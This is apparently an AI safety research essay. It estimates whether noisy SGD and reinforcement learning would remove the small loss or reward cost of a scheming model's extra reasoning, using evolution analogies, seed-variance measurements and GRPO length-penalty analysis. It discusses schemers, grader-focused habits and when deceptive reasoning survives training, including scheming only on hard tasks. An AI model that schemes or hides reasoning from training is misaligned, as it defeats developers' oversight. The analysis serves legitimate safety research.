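Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that Kimura's formula leads to the same kind of distribution as the Gibbs odds for SGD. Suppose that two genotypes, A and B, have fitnesses f_A and f_B, and that mutations between them are equally common in both directions. With s taken as the logarithm of the fitness ratio, which is almost the same for small differences, Kimura's formula gives

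(chance that B replaces A) / (chance that A replaces B) = (f_B / f_A)^(2N−2)

In the long run, replacements in the two directions balance, so the population spends time at each genotype in proportion to f^(2N−2), where f is the genotype's fitness. For a large population, this is approximately exp(2N ln f). Here −ln f corresponds to the loss and 1/(2N) to the effective temperature T.

| Molecular evolution | SGD |
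|---|---|
| Genotype shared by the population | Current weights |
| Minus log fitness | Loss |
| Size of a small selection coefficient | Loss gap, Δ |
| Genetic drift | Gradient noise |
| 1/(2N) | T = ησ²/(2B) |
| Number of genotypes with the same fitness | Volume of a solution |
| Free fitness | Minus free energy |

Free fitness combines log fitness with the number of genotypes that share it, so a large set of slightly worse genotypes can outweigh a single better one. Sella and Hirsh also found that harmful and beneficial replacements are equally common at the steady state, which contradicts a basic claim of the nearly neutral theory. A population can therefore keep acquiring slightly harmful mutations without its fitness declining indefinitely.

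The result requires mutations to be rare enough that one usually spreads or disappears before the next arrives. Wilke and Drummond, in *Population genetics of translational robustness*, state the condition as NU ≪ 1, where U is the mutation rate for the whole sequence. They used the theory to study how genes evolve to tolerate errors in protein production. Faulty copies of a protein can misfold and harm the cell, and the harm grows with how much of that protein the cell makes.

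For scarce proteins, mutation alone determined how error-tolerant the gene became, because the harm was too small for selection to matter. For abundant proteins, selection drove tolerance to its maximum. The theory agreed well with simulations except in a population of 1,000, where NU reached 1, and when very rare improving mutations were combined with very abundant proteins. In the second case, the simulations had not settled even after hundreds of thousands of generations. Language model training may also stop long before the weights reach their long-run distribution.

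In Wilke and Drummond's model, fitness suffered most at intermediate abundance, where the harm was large enough to matter but too small for selection to eliminate. The Gibbs odds imply the same for SGD. With two equally wide solutions, the average loss from sometimes landing on the worse one is

Δ / (1 + exp(Δ/T))

This is greatest when Δ is about 1.3T, and it never exceeds 0.28T. A single imperfection that survives because of noise therefore adds very little loss on average. That offers little reassurance about scheming, because the danger from a schemer doesn't depend on how much loss it adds.

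Both sides of the analogy have exceptions. *A model with Darwinian dynamics on a rugged landscape* (2016) found evidence that population size still acts like an inverse temperature at relatively high mutation rates, but only for averages over time. *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021) objects to equating population size with inverse temperature in general, because a changing environment also adds randomness. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the Gibbs distribution for SGD also holds only in special cases.

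### Random mutations and gradients

Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas the average gradient points toward lower loss. This difference affects the final distribution less than one might expect. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) considered a single network whose weights all change by small random amounts. Changes that lower the loss are always kept, and changes that raise it are kept with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the increase. They proved that, for very small changes, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, and simulations with small but finite changes agreed.

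However, their proof uses the exact loss, so the noise comes from the random changes themselves and is equal in every direction, unlike gradient noise.

Random mutation can also be extremely slow. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) gives a formula for the chance that a random change points within a given angle of the gradient. That chance shrinks rapidly as the number of weights grows. With a billion weights, the cosine of the angle between a random change and the gradient is typically about 0.00003.

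A population must wait for a beneficial mutation to arise and then escape chance loss. If the selection coefficient s is +0.0001, the population size N is 100,000 and each individual has a one-in-a-billion chance of the mutation per generation, a copy that will spread through the population appears about once in 50 million generations. SGD has no such wait because it follows a downhill slope at every step. But a single mutation with a large effect can bypass intermediate forms that would be less fit, while SGD has to pass through the intermediate weights, where a barrier can stop it.

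### One model in place of a population

A mutation can be present in a few individuals while the rest of the population lacks it, whereas each noisy step of SGD changes the model's only set of weights. When mutations are rare, though, the population is nearly uniform, and a single genotype describes it well.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that adaptation can occur without a population. It requires random variation, states that differ in how long they persist, and enough memory for changes to build on one another. Arthur includes neural networks among the examples. To show how much memory helps, Arthur considers a lock with 23 letter wheels that spin once a second. Finding the right phrase would take about 10²⁵ years if all the letters had to be guessed together, but about 10 minutes if correct letters stayed in place.

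Sampling over time can partly substitute for a population. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) compares the noise from small batches to the effect of a population spread over many positions.

Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, use the comparison in the other direction, to explain evolution with ideas from SGD. In their model, each individual meets a randomly chosen environment in each generation, much as each training step uses a random batch. When selection is strong and mutation weak, this reduces the effective population size to approximately

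N / (1 + V/f²)

where f is the average fitness across environments and V is its variance. If fitness typically varies by half its average, the effective size falls by 20 percent. In simulations with 128 individuals, the extra noise favored genotypes that performed more evenly across environments, even though their average fitness was lower. SGD may have a similar preference for solutions with less gradient noise. The simulations used genotypes of only eight sites, so they illustrate the mechanism without showing how strong it would be in a large network.

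### Many changes at once

Under Sella and Hirsh's conditions, selection acts on one mutation at a time. Suppose that, in an effective population of 100,000, each of 1,000 independent sites can have a harmful variant that lowers fitness by 10⁻⁶, for a total possible reduction of 0.001. In the long run, each site has the harmful variant about 45 percent of the time, so about 45 percent of the possible reduction persists. If a single mutation caused the whole reduction, selection would almost always remove it.

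SGD changes all the weights together. When many weights contribute to one downhill path, the gradient adds up their contributions, so the total loss gap should be compared with T. But if the weights can settle independently, each part of the gap must be compared with the noise separately, as in evolution. At the temperature estimated for GPT-2-small, a gap of 10⁻⁵ nats would have to divide into about 400 independent parts before each was smaller than T. Extra reasoning spread over many separate circuits could therefore be harder to remove completely than one circuit with the same total effect on the loss.

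When several mutations are spreading at once, a good mutation can also die out because it arose in an individual with bad ones. Melissa and colleagues (2022) found that competition between linked mutations can have large effects that a single scaled selection coefficient doesn't capture. SGD, by contrast, computes a separate slope for every weight, so it can make a useful change to one weight without making a harmful change to another.

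### Learning rates and population size

In the table of correspondences, cutting the learning rate to a tenth is like increasing the population tenfold, since both reduce the temperature to a tenth. But a lower learning rate slows SGD, while a larger population speeds up evolution by producing more mutations. The 50-million-generation wait would fall to 5 million. Increasing the batch size is more like increasing the population, because it reduces noise without shortening SGD's average step.

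Developers also lower the learning rate on a planned schedule, whereas natural populations change size for reasons unrelated to how well selection is working. By the end of a run, T may correspond to a very large population, in which selection would be highly effective, but the learning rate is then so low that the weights can hardly move.

*Direct From Darwin* (2026), which derives optimizers from evolutionary theory, equates the learning rate with the amount of variation within a lineage. Lowering the rate then requires the lineage to lose variation through random sampling, which adds noise, whereas lowering it in SGD reduces the noise in each step. The effect of a learning rate schedule therefore depends on which evolutionary quantity is used to represent the learning rate.

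### Where the numbers stop matching

Evolution supports the general claim that a noisy search can leave small defects in place, and that with less noise it can remove smaller ones. It doesn't give the threshold for neural networks. Setting 1/(2N) equal to T gives GPT-2-small an equivalent population of about 19 million, but that figure depends on measuring loss per token. If we measured loss per 1,000-token document and adjusted the learning rate to keep every weight update the same, both T and the loss gap would be 1,000 times larger, and the equivalent population would drop to 19,000.

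The 1/N rule also describes only the competition between selection and drift. It leaves out the long travel times and barriers that can keep a loss gap far above T from closing.

In evolutionary biology, a pattern that looks like the result of selection can have another cause. Galtier describes how biologists traced DNA regions rich in the bases G and C to biased gene conversion, a process that passes on G and C more often than A and T regardless of fitness. They had earlier suggested that these regions were an adaptation to warm blood. Similarly, if trained models are rarely schemers, the reason could be selection against the extra computation that scheming requires, or an inductive bias unrelated to performance.

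## Differences in final loss between repeated training runs

Developers can run the same training program twice on the same data and get two models with slightly different losses. The program uses random numbers to choose the initial weights and shuffle the data, and a seed determines which random numbers it uses. Seed variance is the spread in results between runs that differ only in their seeds. For small language models, it is roughly 0.01 nats of loss. Seed variance and the smallest loss gap that SGD can act on are different quantities.

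### Measurements of loss

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, going through the data 16 times. They did five runs for each source of randomness and evaluated every model on the same 4 million tokens of text not used in training. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed.

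Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If final losses are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure is about 0.005 to 0.024 nats, so the three figures are too close to tell apart.

In their study of the effective learning rate, Liu and colleagues measured how much the loss varied between runs of a model with 124 million parameters. Two runs differed by 0.0111 nats on average when their initial weights differed, and by 0.0162 when their data order differed. If the losses are normally distributed, the average difference between two runs is 1.13 times the standard deviation, so these figures correspond to standard deviations of about 0.010 and 0.014. However, the figures describe smoothed training losses averaged over every step after warmup, not final losses. Runs with different data orders also train on different text at any given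 step, so some of the 0.0162 may come from differences in how hard that text was to predict.

Bergsma and colleagues trained a 111-million-parameter model five times at each of several learning rates and decay schedules, and evaluated it on 1.1 billion tokens. They describe the variation between runs as "remarkably low". The exception was a constant learning rate at its highest setting, where the training loss sometimes spiked and some runs never fully recovered.

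Even runs with the same seed can end at different losses. Li and colleagues repeated eight of the runs in their study of Muon, using the same settings and nominally the same seed. The models had 125 million to 720 million parameters and trained on 17 to 49 billion tokens. The final losses of a run and its repeat differed by 0.0001 to 0.0029 nats, with a median of about 0.0008. The eight pairs imply that a single run's final loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0009 nats.

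Differences this small can still change which optimizer appears better. At 720 million parameters, one of the two new optimizers had a final loss 0.0013 nats lower than the other's in the original runs, but 0.0018 nats higher in the repeats.

All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, and Kim and colleagues repeatedly used a small dataset, unlike most pretraining, so seed variance in a frontier model could be quite different from 0.008 nats. This is hard to check because repeating a large run takes as much compute as the original. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, call seed noise too expensive to measure at large scale.

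### Variation in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores usually vary by a larger percentage between repeated runs than loss does. A typical benchmark score is based on a few hundred or a few thousand answers marked right or wrong, whereas the loss uses the model's exact probabilities and is averaged over millions of tokens.

Heineman and colleagues trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between successive checkpoints near the end of a single run. They therefore use the variation between checkpoints in place of seed variance, which takes more compute to measure.

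For OLMo 2 32B, the standard deviation of the score across the last 30 checkpoints was 0.3 percent of the average on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 3.7 percent on HumanEval, a programming test. By comparison, 0.0082 nats is about 0.2 percent of the loss of Kim and colleagues' models.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, estimated the variation between runs of a model with 1.6 billion parameters using less compute than full repeats would need. They took a checkpoint from 90 percent of the way through a run of 160 billion tokens and finished the run three times, each time on different text. The average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, it was 0.9 points. Complete repeats would probably differ more, because these three runs shared most of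 their training.

Models can also have the same average benchmark score despite a real difference in loss. Gao and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained on a third less text, but with each document's web address attached for most of the run. Both averaged 56.7 percent on the benchmarks, although the ordinary model's loss was about 0.03 nats lower, a difference several times the seed variance Kim and colleagues measured.

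### Where the variation comes from

Different initial weights start a run in a different place, and a different data order changes the direction of every step. Hardware can also make runs differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary on parallel processors. Li and colleagues don't say why their same-seed runs differed, but rounding is a likely cause. Kim and colleagues used a setup that reproduces every calculation exactly, so the variation between their runs came entirely from the seeds.

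Training can amplify tiny differences. Where the loss curves downward, as it does near the top of a ridge, gradient descent pushes two nearby sets of weights further apart at every step. If the distance between them grows by 0.1 percent per step, a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ grows to a distance of 1 in about 18,000 steps.

Kim and colleagues cite Jordan (2024) and Summers and Dinneen (2021) as evidence that a small amount of instability is enough to produce most of the variance in final loss. Their own measurements fit this account. If the initial weights and the data order contributed independently, changing both should have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105 nats, but they measured 0.0082. With only five runs, the difference could be due to chance.

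The same-seed repeats, whose standard deviation of 0.0009 nats is about a ninth of Kim and colleagues' figure, are harder to interpret. The initial differences may have been so small that they hadn't finished growing, or Li and colleagues' models, which trained on much more text, might also have varied little between seeds. Repeating the same models with different seeds would settle the question.

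Runs with nearly equal losses can still make quite different predictions. Kim and colleagues combined several runs by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities for each token and rescaling the results so that the probabilities added up to 1. For this kind of average,

loss of combined model = average loss of the runs − average disagreement

where disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, taken from the combined model to each run. Three 300-million-parameter models combined had a loss below 3.43 nats, while their fitted curve puts a single model at about 3.6. The disagreement was therefore about 0.17 nats per token, or 20 times the standard deviation of the runs' losses. Changing only the data order gave most of the benefit of combining runs. These models had gone through a small dataset many times, and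 models trained once on plentiful text might disagree less.

### What the gradient compares

If final loss has a spread of 0.01 nats across seeds, that spread limits only the differences someone can detect by comparing the final losses of separate runs. It doesn't prevent SGD from responding to loss differences below 0.01 nats, because the gradient measures how the loss on the same text changes with small changes to the current weights within a single run.

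If one run's loss is 0.01 nats higher than another's because of an unlucky start, nearby settings of the weights have the same extra loss. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its slope, so the extra loss doesn't hide a downhill direction, though gradient noise within the run can.

Ordinary training would be impossible if the argument were right. A run whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.9 nats over 10,000 steps improves by an average of 10⁻⁵ nats per step, a thousandth of the supposed limit. The data-poisoning experiments described earlier are a more direct counterexample, because the trick those models learned probably lowered their average loss by less than a millionth of a nat.

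Low seed variance does not imply that SGD is sensitive to small loss gaps either. The toy case from the first section, where solutions A and B differ in loss by 0.001 nats, is a counterexample.

| Learning rate | Average loss above B's | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 nats | 0.00005 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 nats | 0.00004 nats |

Runs at the lower rate stop far short of B, but the spread between runs is almost the same at both rates because it measures only how much the runs differ from one another. Likewise, if every training run left a schemer's extra reasoning in place, the resulting loss would add nothing to seed variance.

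### How many runs an observer needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether scheming raises the final loss by 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, an estimate of the speed cost derived in a later section. They train n models that scheme and n that don't, all with different seeds. If each run's final loss has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a gap of Δ to equal z standard errors, they need

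n = 2(zσ/Δ)²

If final loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ = 0.008 nats, it takes 2 × (3 × 0.008/0.00004)², or 720,000, runs of each kind for a true difference of 0.00004 nats to equal three standard errors. Even with that many runs, the measured difference has only a 50% chance of reaching three standard errors.

The experiment would take about 8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations with models like those of Kim and colleagues. That is roughly seven times the computation that Heineman and colleagues list for OLMo 2 32B, which was trained on 6 trillion tokens.

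Pairing the runs can reduce the number. Each pair consists of one run of each kind, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. Good or bad luck that affects both runs equally then cancels when the researchers subtract one loss from the other. If the correlation between paired runs is ρ, the number of pairs needed is

n = 2(1 − ρ)(zσ/Δ)²

A correlation of 0.99 between paired runs would reduce the number needed from 720,000 to 7,200. Researchers already pair runs for larger comparisons. Bergsma and colleagues, for example, used the same seed for every schedule in their main experiments.

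Two earlier measurements suggest how much pairing might help. For the 124-million-parameter model, Liu and colleagues' runs with shared seeds and matched effective learning rates differed by 0.0018 to 0.0026 nats on average, a quarter or less of the difference between runs with different seeds. Li and colleagues' same-seed repeats differed even less. The table estimates how many pairs would be needed to detect a gap of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats at three standard errors, based on the spread of these differences and on a hypothetical case of much closer pairing.

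| Pairing | Standard deviation of the difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (different seeds) | 0.0113 nats | 720,000 |
| Same seeds, different but matched schedules | 0.0029 nats | 47,000 |
| Same seeds and settings | 0.0012 nats | 8,000 |
| Hypothetical closer pairing | 0.0001 nats | 56 |

The middle rows are only rough guides, because the measurements come from different models and Liu and colleagues' figures aren't final losses.

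Pairing also works only while the two runs stay similar. Making one model a schemer changes its weights, and training can amplify that change as it amplifies a rounding error. Exactly reproducible hardware wouldn't prevent this. Researchers could limit the divergence by starting both runs from a late checkpoint, as Gao and colleagues did, and giving them the same remaining data. But this shorter comparison wouldn't show how scheming affects the loss over a whole run.

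Testing two finished models on the same text takes far less compute. With the token-to-token standard deviations from the earlier examples, 0.01 and 0.1 nats, detecting a gap of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats takes about 560,000 and 56 million independent tokens, respectively. But this comparison would show that scheming caused the gap only if the two models were alike in every other way.

### Slack between runs

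Training runs with different seeds reach solutions whose losses differ by far more than a small speed penalty. With a standard deviation of 0.008 nats, two runs differ by about 0.009 nats on average, more than 200 times the estimated penalty of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. If the standard deviation in a frontier model were ten times smaller, the average difference would still be more than 20 times the penalty. Even the median difference between Li and colleagues' same-seed repeats was almost 20 times the penalty.

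A developer therefore can't identify a schemer from a final loss slightly higher than expected. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would hardly help either. Suppose only one of two runs produces a schemer, and scheming adds 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats to the loss. The chance that the model with the lower loss is the honest one is about 50.1 percent.

This variation is a kind of slack between runs. If the seed determines early on whether a model becomes a schemer, and no downhill path leads out of scheming, the small increase in loss from a schemer's extra reasoning would do almost nothing to prevent scheming. If there is a downhill path, the gradient could still remove that reasoning within a run, even if the run ends 0.009 nats above another for unrelated reasons.

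## Small reward differences in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train language models further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as math problems, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. One attempt, or episode, can run to tens of thousands of tokens but receive only a single pass or fail. Small differences between strategies are therefore much harder to resolve than in pretraining. The main exception is a penalty on long answers, which can produce a strong signal even when tiny.

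### One reward for every token

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible answers. Nobody can compute that sum, but the slope of π(y) equals π(y) times the slope of ln π(y). This turns the gradient into an average over answers that the model actually samples:

gradient of expected reward = average of R(y) × ∇ ln π(y)

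Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive most current methods from this formula, the policy gradient. Since ln π(y) is a sum over tokens, one episode of H tokens gives the estimate

R × (∇ ln π(token 1) + … + ∇ ln π(token H))

The same R multiplies every token's term in the gradient, even if a single step decided whether a 10,000-token solution passed. Over many episodes the terms from irrelevant tokens cancel, because those tokens turn up about equally often in passes and failures, but in any one batch they add noise.

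The terms for different tokens are uncorrelated, so their average squared lengths add up. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use this to show that the variance of an episode's gradient is at most proportional to H when rewards are between 0 and 1. They also measured the gradient noise scale in two simulated control tasks. Making the episodes 40 times as long, from 5 to 200 actions, raised it about 41-fold for a pendulum (from 13 to 533 episodes) and about 28-fold for a running robot (from 144 to 4,032 episodes).

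### Baselines and group normalization

Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from every reward changes the noise in the gradient but not its average. The average stays the same because probabilities add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇ ln π(y) zero. If a model gets a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and it passes 90 percent of the time, subtracting a baseline of 0.9 lowers the average squared reward from 0.9 to 0.09. The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the model usually does from the same position.

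Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partial answer, so different tokens can have different advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small constant like the one in Adam. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all the rewards in a group are equal, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

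A critic reduces noise, but its mistakes can bias the gradient. In math training with a 3-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues found that the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at batches of 4 and 16 episodes. At 1,024 episodes, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. Better baselines can also help. Li, Xu and colleagues report in *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) that, with their baseline, groups of 4 answers performed as well as groups of 32.

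### Episodes needed to resolve a small difference

Suppose one strategy passes 50 percent of the time and another 50.1 percent. A single pass or fail has a standard deviation of 0.5. By the formula used earlier to compare training runs, the difference of 0.001 equals three standard errors after

n = 2 × (3 × 0.5 / 0.001)² = 4.5 million episodes per strategy

The policy gradient does no better than an observer who simply counts passes. Let the model use the second strategy with probability p, and let one number, the log-odds of p, control the choice. With a baseline equal to the average reward, the gradient reaches the same three-to-one ratio of signal to noise after about

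2.25 million / (p(1 − p)) episodes in total

The total is 9 million when the model uses both strategies equally and about 227 million when it uses one of them only 1 percent of the time. Without a baseline, these numbers double.

For comparison, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 5.3 million episodes, based on 10,400 steps with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. Even if the episodes were split equally between the strategies, a run of that size could not resolve a difference smaller than about 0.13 percentage points at three standard errors. Current frontier runs may be much larger, but developers rarely publish the figures.

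In pretraining, the model is given the correct answer for every token it predicts. Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning with episodes of thousands of tokens absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning. A pass-or-fail reward contains at most one bit. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its weights per training token, though storage is only a rough guide to how much a model learned.

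An episode provides far less than one bit of information about a small difference in pass rate, because its outcome is mostly luck. If a strategy passes 50.1 percent of the time, each outcome provides on average about three millionths of a bit of evidence that its pass rate isn't 50 percent.

Reinforcement learning works anyway, which the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats as a puzzle. It may work partly because the useful changes are large and simple. In Thinking Machines' math experiments, training about 3 million added weights worked as well as training all 8 billion weights of the model. Detecting an improvement in the pass rate from 50 to 60 percent at the same three standard errors takes only 450 episodes. Success on such changes is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can detect a difference 100 times smaller.

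### Gradient noise in language models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on math with GRPO at seven batch sizes in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* If a batch gradient is nearly all noise, its length should fall as one over the square root of the batch size, which is an exponent of −0.5. They measured an exponent of −0.47 from 512 to 8,192 answers per batch, so noise dominated even in batches of several thousand answers.

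Between their two largest batches, 16,384 and 32,768 answers, the length fell to 0.823 of its previous value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.707. The earlier two-batch formula then gives a noise scale of about 30,000 answers. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, that would be 150 million tokens, compared with up to about a million tokens for the language models in *OpenGNS* during pretraining. The estimate of 30,000 answers is rough because the gradients came from separate runs with different learning rates. For their PPO runs, the same calculation gives about 1,200 answers from the two largest batches but more than 10,000 from the smaller ones.

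The amount learned per answer hardly changed as the batch size grew to 8,192 answers, provided that the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size. Training with the two larger batch sizes took 60 percent more answers to reach the same accuracy. *Two Clocks* (2026) adds that the critical batch size in this kind of training depends on the learning rate as well as the noise scale.

Noise also depends on the prompts in the batch. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared batches with the same total number of answers, using either one answer per prompt or eight. In a 7-billion-parameter model, eight answers per prompt consistently gave noisier gradients. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) shows that the ratio of noise to signal can rise sharply as a model approaches its best strategy. A small inefficiency remaining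 at the end of training would then be especially hard to remove through pass rates alone.

### How normalization amplifies a length penalty

Now suppose that developers subtract a millionth of a point from an answer's reward for each token it contains. Two groups of four answers show what GRPO does with this penalty. All four answers are correct in the first group, and only two are correct in the second.

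| Group | Answer | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 900 tokens | 0.9991 | +1.41 | +0.0001 |
| All correct | 1,000 tokens (two answers) | 0.9990 | 0 | 0 |
| All correct | 1,100 tokens | 0.9989 | −1.41 | −0.0001 |
| Mixed | Correct, 900 tokens | 0.9991 | +1.0002 | +0.5001 |
| Mixed | Correct, 1,100 tokens | 0.9989 | +0.9998 | +0.4999 |
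| Mixed | Wrong, 1,000 tokens (two answers) | −0.0010 | −1.0000 | −0.5000 |

In the all-correct group, a saving of 100 tokens earns a larger advantage than a correct answer does in the mixed group. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, give the general reason. When every answer is correct, the rewards differ only by the penalty β times the length, so β appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation and cancels:

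advantage ≈ −(length − average length) / (standard deviation of length)

Halving β has no effect until the penalties are small enough for ε to matter. With ε = 0.0001, the advantage would be 0.59 instead of 1.41. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

Distinguishing two strategies takes 2 × (3/d)² episodes of each, where d is the difference between them divided by the standard deviation of the quantity that training compares. Suppose training compares answer lengths, and some extra reasoning adds 20 tokens to answers whose lengths otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 500 tokens. Then d is 0.04, and the formula gives 11,250 episodes per strategy.

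| What separates the strategies | d | Episodes per strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of 50% or 50.1%, no length penalty | 0.002 | 4.5 million |
| 20 tokens at 0.000001 each, pass or fail dominates the reward | 0.00004 | 11 billion |
| 20 tokens at 0.0002 each, pass or fail dominates the reward | 0.008 | 280,000 |
| 20 tokens at any penalty well above ε, all answers correct, GRPO | 0.04 | 11,000 |

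Several variants avoid this amplification. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so a tiny penalty gives a tiny advantage. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. A third variant divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which stays large as long as some prompts produce both passes and failures. But if nearly every answer in every batch is correct, omitting the division may not help much, because Adam rescales small gradients.

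Normalization amplifies any small difference in reward, including meaningless ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards came from a noisy learned grader, but had little effect when they were clean passes and failures. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference between the variants in short runs with a 1-billion-parameter model. The length effect requires a penalty and many all-correct groups, so there was no reason to expect it in those runs.

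### How much length penalties shorten reasoning

Length penalties can shorten a model's responses quickly. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) gave correct answers a higher reward if they were short for their prompt. After 100 steps, a 7-billion-parameter model used about 50 percent fewer tokens on grade-school math, 30 percent fewer on harder problems and 16 percent fewer on competition problems, with almost no loss of accuracy. They didn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, but did divide the lengths by their own standard deviation before computing the penalty, which also makes the signal depend on relative length.

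Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, penalized length by giving no reward to any answer over a fixed limit. With normalization over the whole batch and several other changes, they shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by more than 70 percent without losing accuracy. Early in training, all 16 answers failed for nearly half the prompts. Later, all 16 succeeded for about 40 percent. When they kept such prompts in training, answers shrank to about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000. They attribute this to overfitting to easy prompts, but that explanation seems incomplete, because answers with equal rewards should have advantages close to zero.

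Length penalties can also remove reasoning needed for correct answers. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a 1-billion-parameter model whose answers shrank from 78 to 29 tokens while its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The penalty was 0.005 per token, so the average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, although the developers probably did not intend to lose so much accuracy for shorter answers.

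### Strategies the model never samples

All of these calculations assume that the model tries both strategies. A strategy it never samples gets no reinforcement, however good it would be. Suppose a token has probability q and its log-odds can vary freely. In pretraining, when that token is the right one, the gradient on its log-odds is 1 − q, which is largest when q is small. In reinforcement learning, if that token earns a reward of 1 and every other token earns 0, the average gradient is q(1 − q). When q is one in a million, the pretraining gradient is nearly 1, while the average reinforcement learning gradient is about a millionth.

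A run of 5.3 million episodes would sample a one-in-a-million strategy about five times. Five samples could be enough to learn the strategy if it turned failure into success on an important task, but they would be far too few if it gained only 0.1 percentage points.

If a schemer reasons about its plans in every episode, training can't reward it for leaving that reasoning out. But the amount of reasoning will probably vary from one answer to the next, and training can favor answers with less of it, which makes answers with even less more likely. Training can therefore shorten the reasoning gradually more easily than it can suddenly give the model different motives.

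### Habits that transfer between environments

A model usually trains in many environments, meaning different kinds of task with their own graders. A toy model shows why this favors general habits. Suppose that each episode either contains a certain habit, such as thinking about what the grader will reward, or doesn't. If the habit has probability p and raises the expected reward by g, the policy gradient changes its log-odds at a rate proportional to

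p(1 − p) × g

A rare habit grows very slowly at first. Meanwhile, the model learns skills specific to each environment. Once these earn as much reward as the habit does, g falls to zero and the habit stops growing.

With N similar environments, if a fraction c of each update carries over to the others, the habit grows 1 + c(N − 1) times as fast. Local skills, which don't transfer, gain nothing from the extra environments. Suppose the habit would take 100,000 updates to become common in a single environment, while local skills catch up in 1,000. If c is one half, about 200 environments are enough for the habit to become common before the local skills catch up. If the habit starts ten times rarer, it takes about 2,000 environments.

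Small reductions in reward add up in the same way. If a schemer's extra reasoning lowers the pass rate by 0.1 percentage points in every environment, and updates against it transfer fully, the 9 million episodes can come from 1,000 environments with 9,000 episodes each. Without transfer, each environment would need its own 9 million. But a schemer's thoughts about how training works may also help it earn reward in some environments. If they raise reward on average across environments, transfer will strengthen them.

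The toy model assumes that habits and local skills are independent and that transfer adds up linearly. Real training may violate both assumptions, so the numbers of environments are only illustrative.

### When training would trim a schemer's visible reasoning

Without a length penalty, extra reasoning reduces reward only if it causes mistakes or makes the model run out of tokens. Some models do lose reward by running out. Chang, Zhu and colleagues found that 23 percent of the answers a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to finish within 8,192 tokens already contained the right answer. If a model finishes comfortably within its limit, a few sentences about scheming could remain in its reasoning throughout a very long training run.

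With a length penalty, whether extra reasoning survives training depends on how hard the tasks are. On tasks the model always gets right, reasoning that doesn't contribute to the answer only lowers the reward, and GRPO would remove it quickly even if the penalty were tiny. On tasks the model sometimes fails, the reasoning's effect on accuracy also matters. At a penalty of 0.0002 per token, 20 tokens lower the average reward as much as a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the pass rate, so 20 tokens of reasoning raise the reward overall if they improve the pass rate by more than that. The model might also learn to scheme only on hard tasks, where long reasoning has other benefits.

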